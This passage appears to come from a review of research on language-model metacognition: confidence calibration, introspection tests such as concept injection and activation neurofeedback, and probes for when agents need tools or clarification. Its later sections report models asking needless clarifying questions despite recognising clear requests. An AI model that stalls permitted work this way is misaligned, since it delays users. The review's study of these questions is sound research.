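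### How good recent models' ratings are

Kumaran's four reasoning models show how much calibration depends on the test.

| Model | MMLU-Pro: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | HLE: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.0% | 0.011 | 0.68 | 31.8% | 0.476 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 235B, reasoning | 87.1% | 0.052 | 0.69 | 8.8% | 0.674 | 0.63 |
| Kimi K2 | 82.6% | 0.110 | 0.58 | 19.5% | 0.665 | 0.62 |
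| GPT-oss-120B | 86.1% | 0.052 | 0.78 | 7.0% | 0.431 | 0.59 |

On MMLU-Pro the ratings look well calibrated, mainly because the models are usually right and usually confident. On HLE their accuracy drops sharply, but their ratings don't drop nearly enough to match. Gemini 3 Flash's ECE of 0.011 is therefore weak evidence that it can spot its own errors.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) reports more favourable results for some models. In March and April 2026, Cacioli asked 33 models to answer questions from MMLU, an easier four-option test of academic and professional subjects, and to state their confidence from 0 to 100. The AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Gemma 3 1B, which is no better than guessing, to 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6. Ratings were most informative on applied and professional subjects, with an average AUROC of 0.75, and least informative on formal reasoning and natural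 science, at about 0.66. Differences in difficulty do not easily explain this, because the models got the applied questions wrong most often.

Gemma 4 31B scored 0.77 in this test, compared with 0.53 on SimpleQA and 0.64 on MMLU-Pro in Kumaran's tests. The questions probably account for part of the difference. Kumaran's version of SimpleQA includes a wrong option chosen to resemble the right one, and Gemma 4 picked that option in 80% of its errors. Such errors are hard to detect, so one test can't establish how good a model's ratings are in general.

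A newer model's AUROC can rise because it reports lower confidence in its errors, or because it correctly answers questions that the older model got wrong with high confidence. Cacioli looked at questions that an older model had answered wrongly with a confidence of at least 70. Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of Gemma 3 27B's confident errors, but confidence in the remaining errors hardly fell, so its improvement came mostly from answering more questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected only 35% of Opus 4.1's confident errors, but average confidence in the rest fell from 89 to 81, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring.

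However, Opus's average confidence fell by about as much on the questions that Opus 4.5 now answered correctly, from 86 to 78. Within this set, the newer model was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Its overall AUROC still rose, from 0.71 to 0.80, so it may have become more cautious on difficult kinds of questions without being able to tell which of its answers to them were wrong.

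Good ratings also do not guarantee good decisions about which answers to keep. Twenty of the models took Cacioli's earlier battery, in which they kept or withdrew each answer and chose whether to bet on it. Across these models, how well the choices separated right from wrong answers did not correlate with how well the ratings did so on MMLU. In the battery, DeepSeek R1 withdrew 95% of its right answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96% of its wrong ones, yet their ratings on MMLU had an AUROC of about 0.77. By contrast, the choices of Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B in the battery carried usable information, but their ratings on MMLU were close to guessing.

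This is compatible with Kumaran's finding that ratings track decisions, because Kumaran compared answers within each model, while Cacioli compared models with one another, on different questions. It also makes a complete lack of monitoring a less likely explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro keeping every answer. But a useful rating on MMLU does not show that the model doubted the particular wrong answers it kept in the battery. Collecting ratings and decisions on the same questions, as Kumaran did, would show whether it doubted them.

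## Experiments on introspection

A model can describe itself correctly without introspecting. It may have learned from its training text which questions people find hard, or it may judge its own answer as it would judge anyone else's. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes such a case involving temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. A model seemed able to report its own temperature after writing a sentence, but later work showed that its report depended on the style of the sentence. When asked to write a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature regardless of the real setting, and another model that read the same text could infer the temperature equally well.

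Tests of introspection look for privileged access, meaning knowledge a model has of itself that an outside observer could not get from the same text. Some tests compare the model with an outside observer that has the same evidence. Others change the model's activations while keeping the text the same, then check whether the model's self-report changes.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. A typical question quotes a prompt, such as an unfinished sentence from Wikipedia, and asks for the second character of the reply the model would give. The model must answer without writing out its reasoning. The researchers run the quoted prompt separately to find the right answer.

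Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, trained a second model on as many examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task. The last row of the table comes from a separate test of whether a model gives way to hints or questions such as "Are you sure?"

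| Behaviour to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, new tasks | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, new tasks | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, giving way to pressure | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

On the new tasks, GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability cannot explain the advantage. More examples did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. When the researchers trained GPT-4o to behave differently, without giving it new examples of self-prediction, its predictions matched its new behaviour (35.4%) more often than its old behaviour (21.7%).

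Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model would internally produce the likely continuation, "Fuji", and then pick out the "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the main character of a story. It would also mean that the model makes its prediction by running the computation it would use to reply, without observing any of its own states. Another model cannot run the same computation because its weights are different. Ackerman's Second Chance Game, in which a model has to avoid its own earlier answer, may draw on the same ability.

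Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise another objection: a model may predict itself well simply because no other model is as similar to it. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability. They also asked each model which sentence was better English. If model A can introspect, its stated preferences should follow its own probabilities more closely than those of a near-identical model B. In simplified form, they fitted

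$$\text{corr}(M_A, D_B) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{corr}(D_A, D_B) + \beta_2\,[A \neq B]$$

$M_A$ is the strength of A's stated preference, and $D_B$ is the strength of the preference implied by B's probabilities. The last term is 1 for two different models and 0 when a model is paired with itself, so privileged access would make $\beta_2$ negative. The estimate was about +0.05 for models from the same family and for unrelated models, and did not differ significantly from zero for models that differed only in their random starting weights. An experiment on choosing the next word gave similar results.

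This evidence is also limited. No correlation between stated preferences and probabilities was above 0.25, even within one model, so any within-model advantage would be hard to detect. Only one family, OLMo 2, included models with different random starts, and those models were small. Song and colleagues also did not train their models to report on themselves, whereas Binder and colleagues' models needed such training. The result therefore does not refute *Looking Inward*, but it suggests a control that the paper lacks, in which the second model is nearly identical to the first rather than from another company.

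The same problem affects *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). It found that a model's own explanation of its answer was more useful for predicting its behaviour than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer. The other explanations came only from different model families, so similarity could account for the difference. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself.

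For confidence, the most relevant question is whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage in models from five families, with or without training for the task. But *Masked by Consensus* (2026) warns that agreement between models can hide an advantage. If two models both succeed or both fail on 90 of 100 questions, a classifier that reads one model's activations can predict most of the other's results, and only the remaining ten questions can reveal self-knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models' P(IK) on questions that only one of them answered correctly, and found a small difference in each model's favour.

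### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed. To obtain a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. In the test, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream from just before the question until the end of the reply.

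Adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to mention bread in any conversation, so naming the injected word is weak evidence of introspection. Reporting that something has been injected requires more than this tendency. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the thought correctly.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. By the formula used for opt-out tests, these rates imply a signal with an AUROC of at least 0.60. Injection did not make the models say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree cannot explain the result. When Lindsey did not explain the experiment and just asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only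 two of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

Macar, Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), finding moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. They conclude that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether two large open models could detect injected concepts, using 821 concepts. At the most favourable layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection on 53.9% of trials and Llama 3.1 405B on 31.7%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 such trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. These rates exclude incoherent replies, and the researchers accepted settings in which as few as 5% of replies were coherent.

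The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept than at detecting the injection. They identified it correctly at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is. In another experiment, before asking the question, they inserted the injected word into the conversation as if the model had said it. This improved identification more than detection, which suggests that the two depend on different processes.

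Some of the reported detections may not be introspection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where this was rare, strong injections led it to claim in 29% of its coherent replies that it could feel hands. Qwen still detected injections at that layer more often than it made any of these false claims, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of introspection there. Accuracy also depends on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection lowered Llama 70B's accuracy on a similar task from 75.2% to 37.9%, but it helped Qwen models.

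Models may also detect injections more often than they report them. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which the models denied any injection, converting each layer's activations directly into token probabilities. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed it. This resembles a knowing-doing gap, except that the action is a report.

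*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this counts as introspection. A model might represent its own state as abnormal, or it might react to an irregularity and then report it, much as it could report an odd word in a text. Lindsey did not show directly that the models represent their own states. The paper also cites a Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms after being trained for the task. However, such training may create a new mechanism rather than reveal an existing one.

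### Reading and moving a score

Injected vectors are artificial, so *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report activations that arise naturally. It adapted neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and try to change it.

The researchers chose a direction $w$ in a model's activations. For each of many sentences about moral or immoral behaviour, they averaged the activations over the tokens to get $\bar h$ and assigned a label according to a cut-off $\theta$:

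$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot \bar h > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The prompt gave Llama 3.1 8B a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label a new one. The model improved with more examples. It did best when $w$ separated moral from immoral sentences, and less well when $w$ had no obvious meaning. Its accuracy was well below an ideal observer's, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models can monitor only part of their internal activity.

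However, the sentences contain clues to the labels. If "Helping others in need is a kind act" has the label 1 and a sentence that excuses harm has the label 0, a reader with no access to the activations can guess the rule. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples. One could check this directly by giving the same examples to a different model and seeing whether it predicts the labels equally well.

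They also asked models to move their activations towards a given label. The effect was large when a model could write its own sentence, but a model can produce that effect just by writing something kind. The effect was much smaller when the researchers supplied the sentence. Aoki and colleagues point out that even this smaller effect may not require access to the activations, because a model that plans to write a moral sentence may carry traces of that plan while it processes the supplied one.

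Aoki and colleagues removed the labelled examples. They told four models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without saying that the score came from a probe on the model's activations. The score rewarded a higher probe output in one condition and a lower one in another. They tested 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and outcome, where the outcome was either the probe's output or the model's own classification of the sentence. In 45 of them, the two conditions differed significantly in the right direction, but every effect was small.

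Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models lacked reliable control. The number of results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests is unlikely to be due to chance, but these results need not reflect control either. More than half came from the dataset on positive and negative sentiment. The probe's output tended to rise during these sessions under either scoring rule, so the scores shown to the model would rise when the rule rewarded positivity and fall when it rewarded negativity. High scores might make the conversation seem more positive and shift the activations without any attempt at control.

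Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* by keeping the scoring rule the same and telling the model either to raise or lower the score. They used 42 measures of activations, most of them hard to guess from the text, on a scale where the scores of nearly all ordinary sentences span 100 points.

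In the first experiment, one model wrote sentences, and the score came from the activations of either the same model or another one. By turn 20, Gemma 4 31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Neither did significantly better on itself than its skill as a writer predicted, so the models' success came at least partly from learning which sentences changed the score.

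In the second experiment, the researchers supplied the same sentence at every turn, which left the models no text to choose. To remove the effect of the instructions alone, they subtracted results from sessions with random scores. If $\tau^{\max}$ and $\tau^{\min}$ are the resulting changes under instructions to raise and lower the score, the measure of control is

$$\tau^{\max} - \tau^{\min}$$

After 30 turns, three of the ten models showed some control: Qwen3.5-27B (a difference of 1.8 points), Qwen3.6-27B (1.1) and Gemma 4 31B (0.4). For the other seven, the difference was at most 0.2 points in either direction. Qwen3.5-27B's difference amounts to an average of 0.9 points in each direction, compared with 11 when it could write its own sentences. A few models therefore have some control over their activations that does not depend on choosing words, but it is very weak, and Baldelli and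 colleagues do not know how it works.

### Reports of belief states

These retests examined whether models can change their activations. In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) kept the text fixed and tested whether models can report their activations. Their measure is also closer to confidence, because it estimates how strongly a model's activations represent one possible answer.

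They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B factual questions, often with a false claim in the prompt, such as that George Auriol worked in London rather than Paris. While the model reasoned, they took its activation vectors one at a time and inserted each into a separate prompt, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned the answer $b$. With $\psi = 1$ if it did and 0 if it did not, the dominance of $b$ over $n$ tokens and $L$ layers is

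$$\text{BD}(b) = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

If 300 of 1,000 vectors produce "Paris", its dominance is 0.3. The models usually chose the answer with the higher dominance. Adding activations that encoded the rejected answer shifted the difference between the two answers' logits in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. But any shift counted, however small, so these are not the rates at which the final answer changed.

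To test self-reports, the researchers showed each model 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high dominance, without explaining the labels. They then asked it to label new questions. Gemma labelled 42% to 48% of factual questions correctly and Llama 46% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. On puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, Gemma scored 39% to 43% and Llama was close to chance.

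The prompts again contained clues. In Gemma, the true answer's dominance was typically 0.45 higher than the false answer's when the prompt made no false claim, and 0.35 lower when the prompt simply asserted the false answer. A model could therefore beat chance by detecting whether a prompt contained a claim.

The researchers then injected activations for the false answer while leaving the question unchanged. On factual questions, Gemma rated the false answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and as low in 20%, down from 54%. Llama's reports also shifted on factual questions, but not on the pronoun puzzles. Changes in the text cannot have caused these shifts, so the reports depend partly on internal states.

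The model's answers may still not be reports about its internal states. An injected "London" could affect the model much as the word "London" in the prompt would, and the model could then apply whatever pattern it had learned from the labelled questions. Lindsey tested a similar possibility by injecting a word while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often both repeat the sentence and name the injected word, so they did not simply confuse the injection with the text. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues did not run an equivalent check.

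### Reporting a state and acting on it

Reporting a state, changing it on request and using confidence to choose an action are three different abilities, and these experiments mostly test the first two. A model could have the third without either of the others. Hampton's monkeys declined memory tests without describing their memories, and a model could likewise abstain on the basis of a signal that it cannot report. It would not need privileged access to its own states either. If the questions it gets wrong are those that look hard to everyone, it can avoid many errors by declining hard-looking questions. An accurate report also does not guarantee that a model will act on its confidence. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence on GPQA was well calibrated, but it still answered almost every question when errors were heavily penalised.

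One of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to control, because the model has to stand by an answer or disown it. Lindsey asked a Claude model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. The model accepted the word as intended more often if Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" before the point where the word appeared. Injecting it afterwards did not have this effect, so the model's judgement depended partly on its activations before the reply. As with the evaluation that Gemma stores after its answer, information from earlier processing affects a later judgement. But this judgement is about whether the word matches what the model was about to produce, not whether it is correct, so the model could accept a wrong answer that it had been about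 to give.

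## Tool calls, clarifying questions and requests for help

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can act on other systems. When uncertain, it can call a tool or ask the user for help instead of answering or abstaining. These choices are harder to judge than abstention because the right one depends on both what the particular model can do alone and how much time, money or effort the help takes.

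### When a model needs a tool

Most earlier studies labelled each question as needing a tool or not, regardless of which model was answering. But a small model may need a calculator for a multiplication that a larger one can do unaided. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines need separately for each model. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A tool counted as unnecessary if all ten answers were right, and as necessary otherwise.

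They then offered each model a tool and recorded whether the model called it. The tool was a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search engine for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The models either called the tool when they didn't need it or failed to call it when they did on 26.5% to 54.0% of the arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of the TruthfulQA questions. The table breaks these figures down, using the published counts.

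| Model and questions | Questions that need a tool | Calls when needed | Calls when not needed | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 14.5% | 75.8% | 44.6% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic | 20.9% | 30.3% | 15.2% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 40.6% | 25.8% | 14.1% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 52.1% | 25.2% | 31.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 26.3% | 32.1% | 17.9% | 31.1% |
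| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 31.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 27.9% | 43.0% | 20.7% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TruthfulQA | 27.2% | 26.1% | 17.5% | 32.8% |

The model was more selective than its mismatch rate suggests. In seven of the eight cases, it called the tool more often when it needed the tool than when it didn't. But a model that never called a tool would have had a mismatch rate equal to the share of questions that need one, which would have been lower than the real model's rate in seven of the eight cases. Like an abstention rate, the mismatch rate depends heavily on how often the model takes the action.

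Some mismatches are also not mistakes. If a model has a probability $p$ of answering a question correctly without help, the chance that the ten-run test labels the question as needing a tool is

$$1 - p^{10}$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 65%, although answering directly could be a reasonable choice, depending on the penalty for a call. If calling a reliable tool deducts a fraction $k$ of the value of a right answer, calling is better when $1 - p > k$. The study did not penalise calls, so Qwen3-8B lost nothing by using the calculator for sums it could have done alone. These 1,526 unnecessary calls account for most of its arithmetic mismatch.

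### Separate probes for need and action

Cheng and colleagues next trained two linear probes on each model's activations, one to predict whether the model needed a tool and the other whether it would call one. They scored the probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of yes-or-no labels agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

The probe for need scored above 0.4 across much of the middle and late layers of most models on arithmetic, but in far fewer places on TruthfulQA. On the same scale, the correlation between needing a tool and calling it, calculated from the published counts, was between −0.07 and 0.23. The probe could therefore identify need from the activations better than the models' tool calls reflected it. The models' yes-or-no answers when asked directly whether they needed a tool were also less accurate than the probe, with correlations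 between −0.04 and 0.23 with need. Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to every TruthfulQA question.

In some models the two probes' directions partly aligned in the middle layers. In the late layers at the last token, just before the model chooses its first word, they were almost at right angles. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, showed the same pattern, with cosine similarities of −0.02 and 0.03 at the final layer. Cheng and colleagues take this to be why recognising a need for a tool does not lead to a call.

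But directions at right angles do not show that two signals are unconnected, and the same caveat applies to Miao and Ungar's probes for accuracy and stated confidence. The labels here were barely correlated, so probes trained on them would be likely to point in different directions, and the angle between them adds little evidence beyond the behavioural mismatch.

To find where the errors arise, Cheng and colleagues treated the need probe's prediction at the last token and layer as the model's belief. For Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, they sorted the questions by whether this prediction was right and whether the model's action matched it. In most errors, the prediction was right but the model acted against it, and many errors occurred where the prediction was almost certain. They conclude that the models fail mainly at turning recognition into action.

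This conclusion depends on treating the probe's output as the model's belief. If a perfect classifier that read only the text of the question replaced the probe, the same analysis would attribute every error to the step from belief to action, even though the classifier contained no information about what the model believed.

An intervention could settle this, but the researchers steered only the action direction. Doing so corrected 94.5% to 100% of the wrong decisions on arithmetic and 66% to 99% on TruthfulQA, so that direction does influence whether a model makes a call. They did not steer the need direction, because no output directly shows what a model believes. But they could have measured the change in calls, since raising the need signal should produce more calls if the model uses it.

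An outside program can still make good use of the need signal. When the researchers used the probe to decide whether to force a calculator call or a direct answer, the mismatch on new arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Never calling the calculator would have cut Qwen's mismatch to about 14%, so most of its improvement did not require a good probe. Llama needed the calculator on about 40% of the problems, so its improvement did require one.

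### When2Tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tools. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 simulated environments in which a model may be unable to do a calculation, lack a fact, or lose track of a long procedure, such as a program with many loops. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks. Some of the hard tasks are about invented people and events, so no model could have learned the answers.

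The six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, used tools freely. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, although it could solve about three quarters of such tasks without tools. Telling the models that calls were expensive reduced calls on both easy and hard tasks. For Qwen3-4B, making one fewer call per task lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones.

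When asked to reason about whether they needed a tool, some Qwen models made fewer calls on easy tasks, but Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. Llama wrote that it would call a tool and then failed to produce a valid call, so the drop is weak evidence of whether it had judged the need correctly.

Sun and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the model would fail a task without tools, using 900 tasks and activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. When the probe's score was below a chosen threshold, they began the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool". When it was above the threshold, they began the reply with a sentence saying that a tool was needed. The model wrote the rest of the reply and could still go against the opening sentence.

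Averaged over the six models, this cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The change in accuracy varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B lost 9.8 points, and Llama 3.3 70B gained 5.2. But the 70B model made about the same number of calls whether the threshold was 0.1 or 0.9, so the probe's outputs can't explain its gain. The Qwen models are better evidence. Qwen3-4B made 38% fewer calls and lost only 0.7 points.

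Models' own answers captured part of the information that the probe read from their activations. In one comparison, Sun and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it could solve each task alone and used the probability of "No" in place of the probe. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 87.1% with this signal, slightly below the 90.4% with the probe.

### Need, difficulty and wording

Neither study shows that the probes detect self-knowledge, because they could be detecting features of the prompt instead. A long chain of additions would look hard to anyone, and a question about an unheard-of person obviously requires a search. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the need for a tool is easier to decode on arithmetic because the difficulty is visible in the expression. They did not compare the probe with a classifier given only the text.

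Sun and colleagues tested this objection with a probe trained to separate easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's results. At about 0.46 calls per task, the probe trained on Qwen3-4B's successes and failures gave an accuracy of 84.8%, against 82.2% for the difficulty probe. The model-specific labels seem to help, but the difficulty probe was also trained on fewer examples (600 instead of 900). Sun and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out surface cues.

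The need probe's AUROC was at least 0.83 at every difficulty level for every model, but this is not decisive either, because each level mixes 15 environments and a probe could succeed by recognising the kinds of task the model usually fails. The Qwen3-4B probe did less well outside the benchmark, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.80 when applied without retraining to six sets of ordinary search questions.

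A test with misleading wording shows how much such probes can depend on cues in the text. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world. On ordinary requests, the probes for four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters got all three properties right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time, compared with 83% to 86% for classifiers that used only the text.

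The researchers then wrote 220 requests whose wording suggested the wrong answer. In one, the user states that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many it lists. The title suggests that the model needs live data, but the number is in the request. The probes' accuracy fell to 58–62%, and the text-only classifiers' to 36–39%. The probes had clearly learned more than word associations, since those favoured the wrong answer, but their large drop shows that they had relied partly on wording.

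The labels in this test describe the request and would be the same for every model. Passing the test would therefore show that activations represent what a task requires, but not that they represent what the model can do. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) also used labels that do not depend on the model. It trained probes on features from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B to predict whether the correct next step in recorded agent tasks was a tool call. It also removed the most important features to see how the probe's output changed, but this does not test whether the model itself uses those features.

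A better test would use questions that one model can answer and another cannot, as Kadavath and colleagues did for predicted knowledge. Cheng and colleagues' data would suit this test because their models often needed tools on different questions. However, Cheng and colleagues did not check whether a model's own activations predicted its need for tools better than another model's activations did.

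### Steering the belief and the decision

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) reports the kind of experiment on clarifying questions that is missing for tool need. A model saw a workspace with three items and a short instruction, such as "send the draft addressed to Sam". It had to either act on an item or ask one question. Each instruction appeared with identical wording in two workspaces, one where a single item matched it and one that made it ambiguous.

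Many models asked a clarifying question even when only one item matched the request. The researchers could study only models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on such clear requests, which left five of the 13 model families they considered. Four of these asked on 84% to 90% of clear requests, and Microsoft's Phi-4 asked on 36%.

They trained one probe to predict whether the model would ask and another to detect whether the request was ambiguous. Both used activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model asks or acts. They treated the ambiguity probe's output as the model's belief about the request.

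To test the decision probe's direction, they changed only the component of the activation $h$ that lies along it. With $\hat d$ as the direction scaled to length 1, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h + (t - h\cdot\hat d)\,\hat d$$

This sets the component to a target value $t$. The component averages $\mu_{\text{ask}}$ when the model asks and $\mu_{\text{act}}$ when it acts. The milder intervention used $t = \mu_{\text{act}}$. The stronger one went twice as far from $\mu_{\text{ask}}$, to $t = 2\mu_{\text{act}} - \mu_{\text{ask}}$. The table shows how many needless questions each intervention turned into actions.

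| Model | Stronger intervention | Milder intervention | Random direction, milder intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 14B | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

Qwen acted on the right item in 95% of the full replies it wrote under the stronger intervention. It had the information it needed to do the task even when it asked a question instead.

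The main figures come from setting the activation well beyond its average for episodes in which the models acted. Setting it to that average changed only 12% to 20% of decisions in four of the families. The random directions are also a weak control, because average activations along them are nearly equal for asking and acting, so the method barely moves the activation. In Gemma, a direction taken from instructions to always or never ask flipped all 76 needless questions at the milder setting, compared with 12% for the decision probe. The intervention in Gemma may therefore change a general style of replying rather than a decision about the particular request.

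Changing the belief had almost no effect in Qwen and Gemma, the only models in which the researchers tried this. Making the request look strongly unambiguous to the model removed at most one of 74 needless questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Making it look ambiguous when the model would otherwise have acted produced no questions in 13 attempts with Qwen and one in 12 with Gemma. With so few attempts, the true rates could be as high as 23% for Qwen and 35% for Gemma.

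The evidence for OLMo and Mistral Nemo is only correlational. As in Qwen and Gemma, the belief probe classified the request as clear even when the model asked for clarification, and the probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the decision direction. Zavattari and colleagues describe the belief as causally inert in all four families, but they have shown this only for Qwen and Gemma.

Phi-4's needless questions, by contrast, seem to follow real uncertainty about the request. On average, the belief probe placed requests that led to needless questions much closer to the boundary between clear and ambiguous than requests on which Phi-4 acted (−12 against −41). For Qwen the averages were −2.2 and −2.7. Consistent with this, in tests on new requests Phi-4 asked about nearly all the ambiguous ones and about a third of the clear ones, whereas Qwen asked about roughly 93% and 84%. But the researchers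 did not steer the belief in Phi-4 either, so they have not shown that it causes the questions.

The experiment distinguishes two reasons a model may ask an unnecessary clarifying question: it misclassifies a clear request as ambiguous (a monitoring fault), or it classifies the request correctly but asks anyway (a control fault). Better detection of ambiguity could help Phi-4, but would do little for a model that already detects ambiguity but does not use the result.

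The null result for belief is limited because the researchers changed only a single direction at the last token, and the model could have used information about ambiguity at earlier tokens or in another form. The belief also concerns the workspace and the instruction, not the model's abilities, so it is not an internal confidence signal. The result is still the clearest causal evidence in this area that a model can represent a relevant fact without using it.

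Zavattari and colleagues also built a controller for Qwen that steered its decision only when the belief probe classified the request as clear and the decision probe predicted that Qwen would ask a question. In three runs of 200 episodes, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. But Qwen acted slightly more often on ambiguous requests, which can be a worse mistake than asking a needless question. Instructing Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions did not help, and the simulated supervisor had to step in more often in every run.

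### Frontier models that rarely ask

Researchers usually can't change the activations of leading commercial models, so the evidence about them is behavioural. It shows that some models ask too little and others ask too much, depending on the task.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and a model picks it from a set of 24. The person cannot see the model's pieces, so a phrase such as "the pink piece" may fit several. For each turn, the researchers separately asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 how likely each piece was to be the one meant, and used the entropy of these probabilities to measure uncertainty.

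Average entropy, measured with natural logarithms, rose from 1.29 for the most detailed descriptions to 2.77 for the vaguest, equivalent to going from an even choice among about four pieces to one among about 16. The error rate rose from 0% to 77%. But the models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, and they usually placed a piece even when they were most uncertain.

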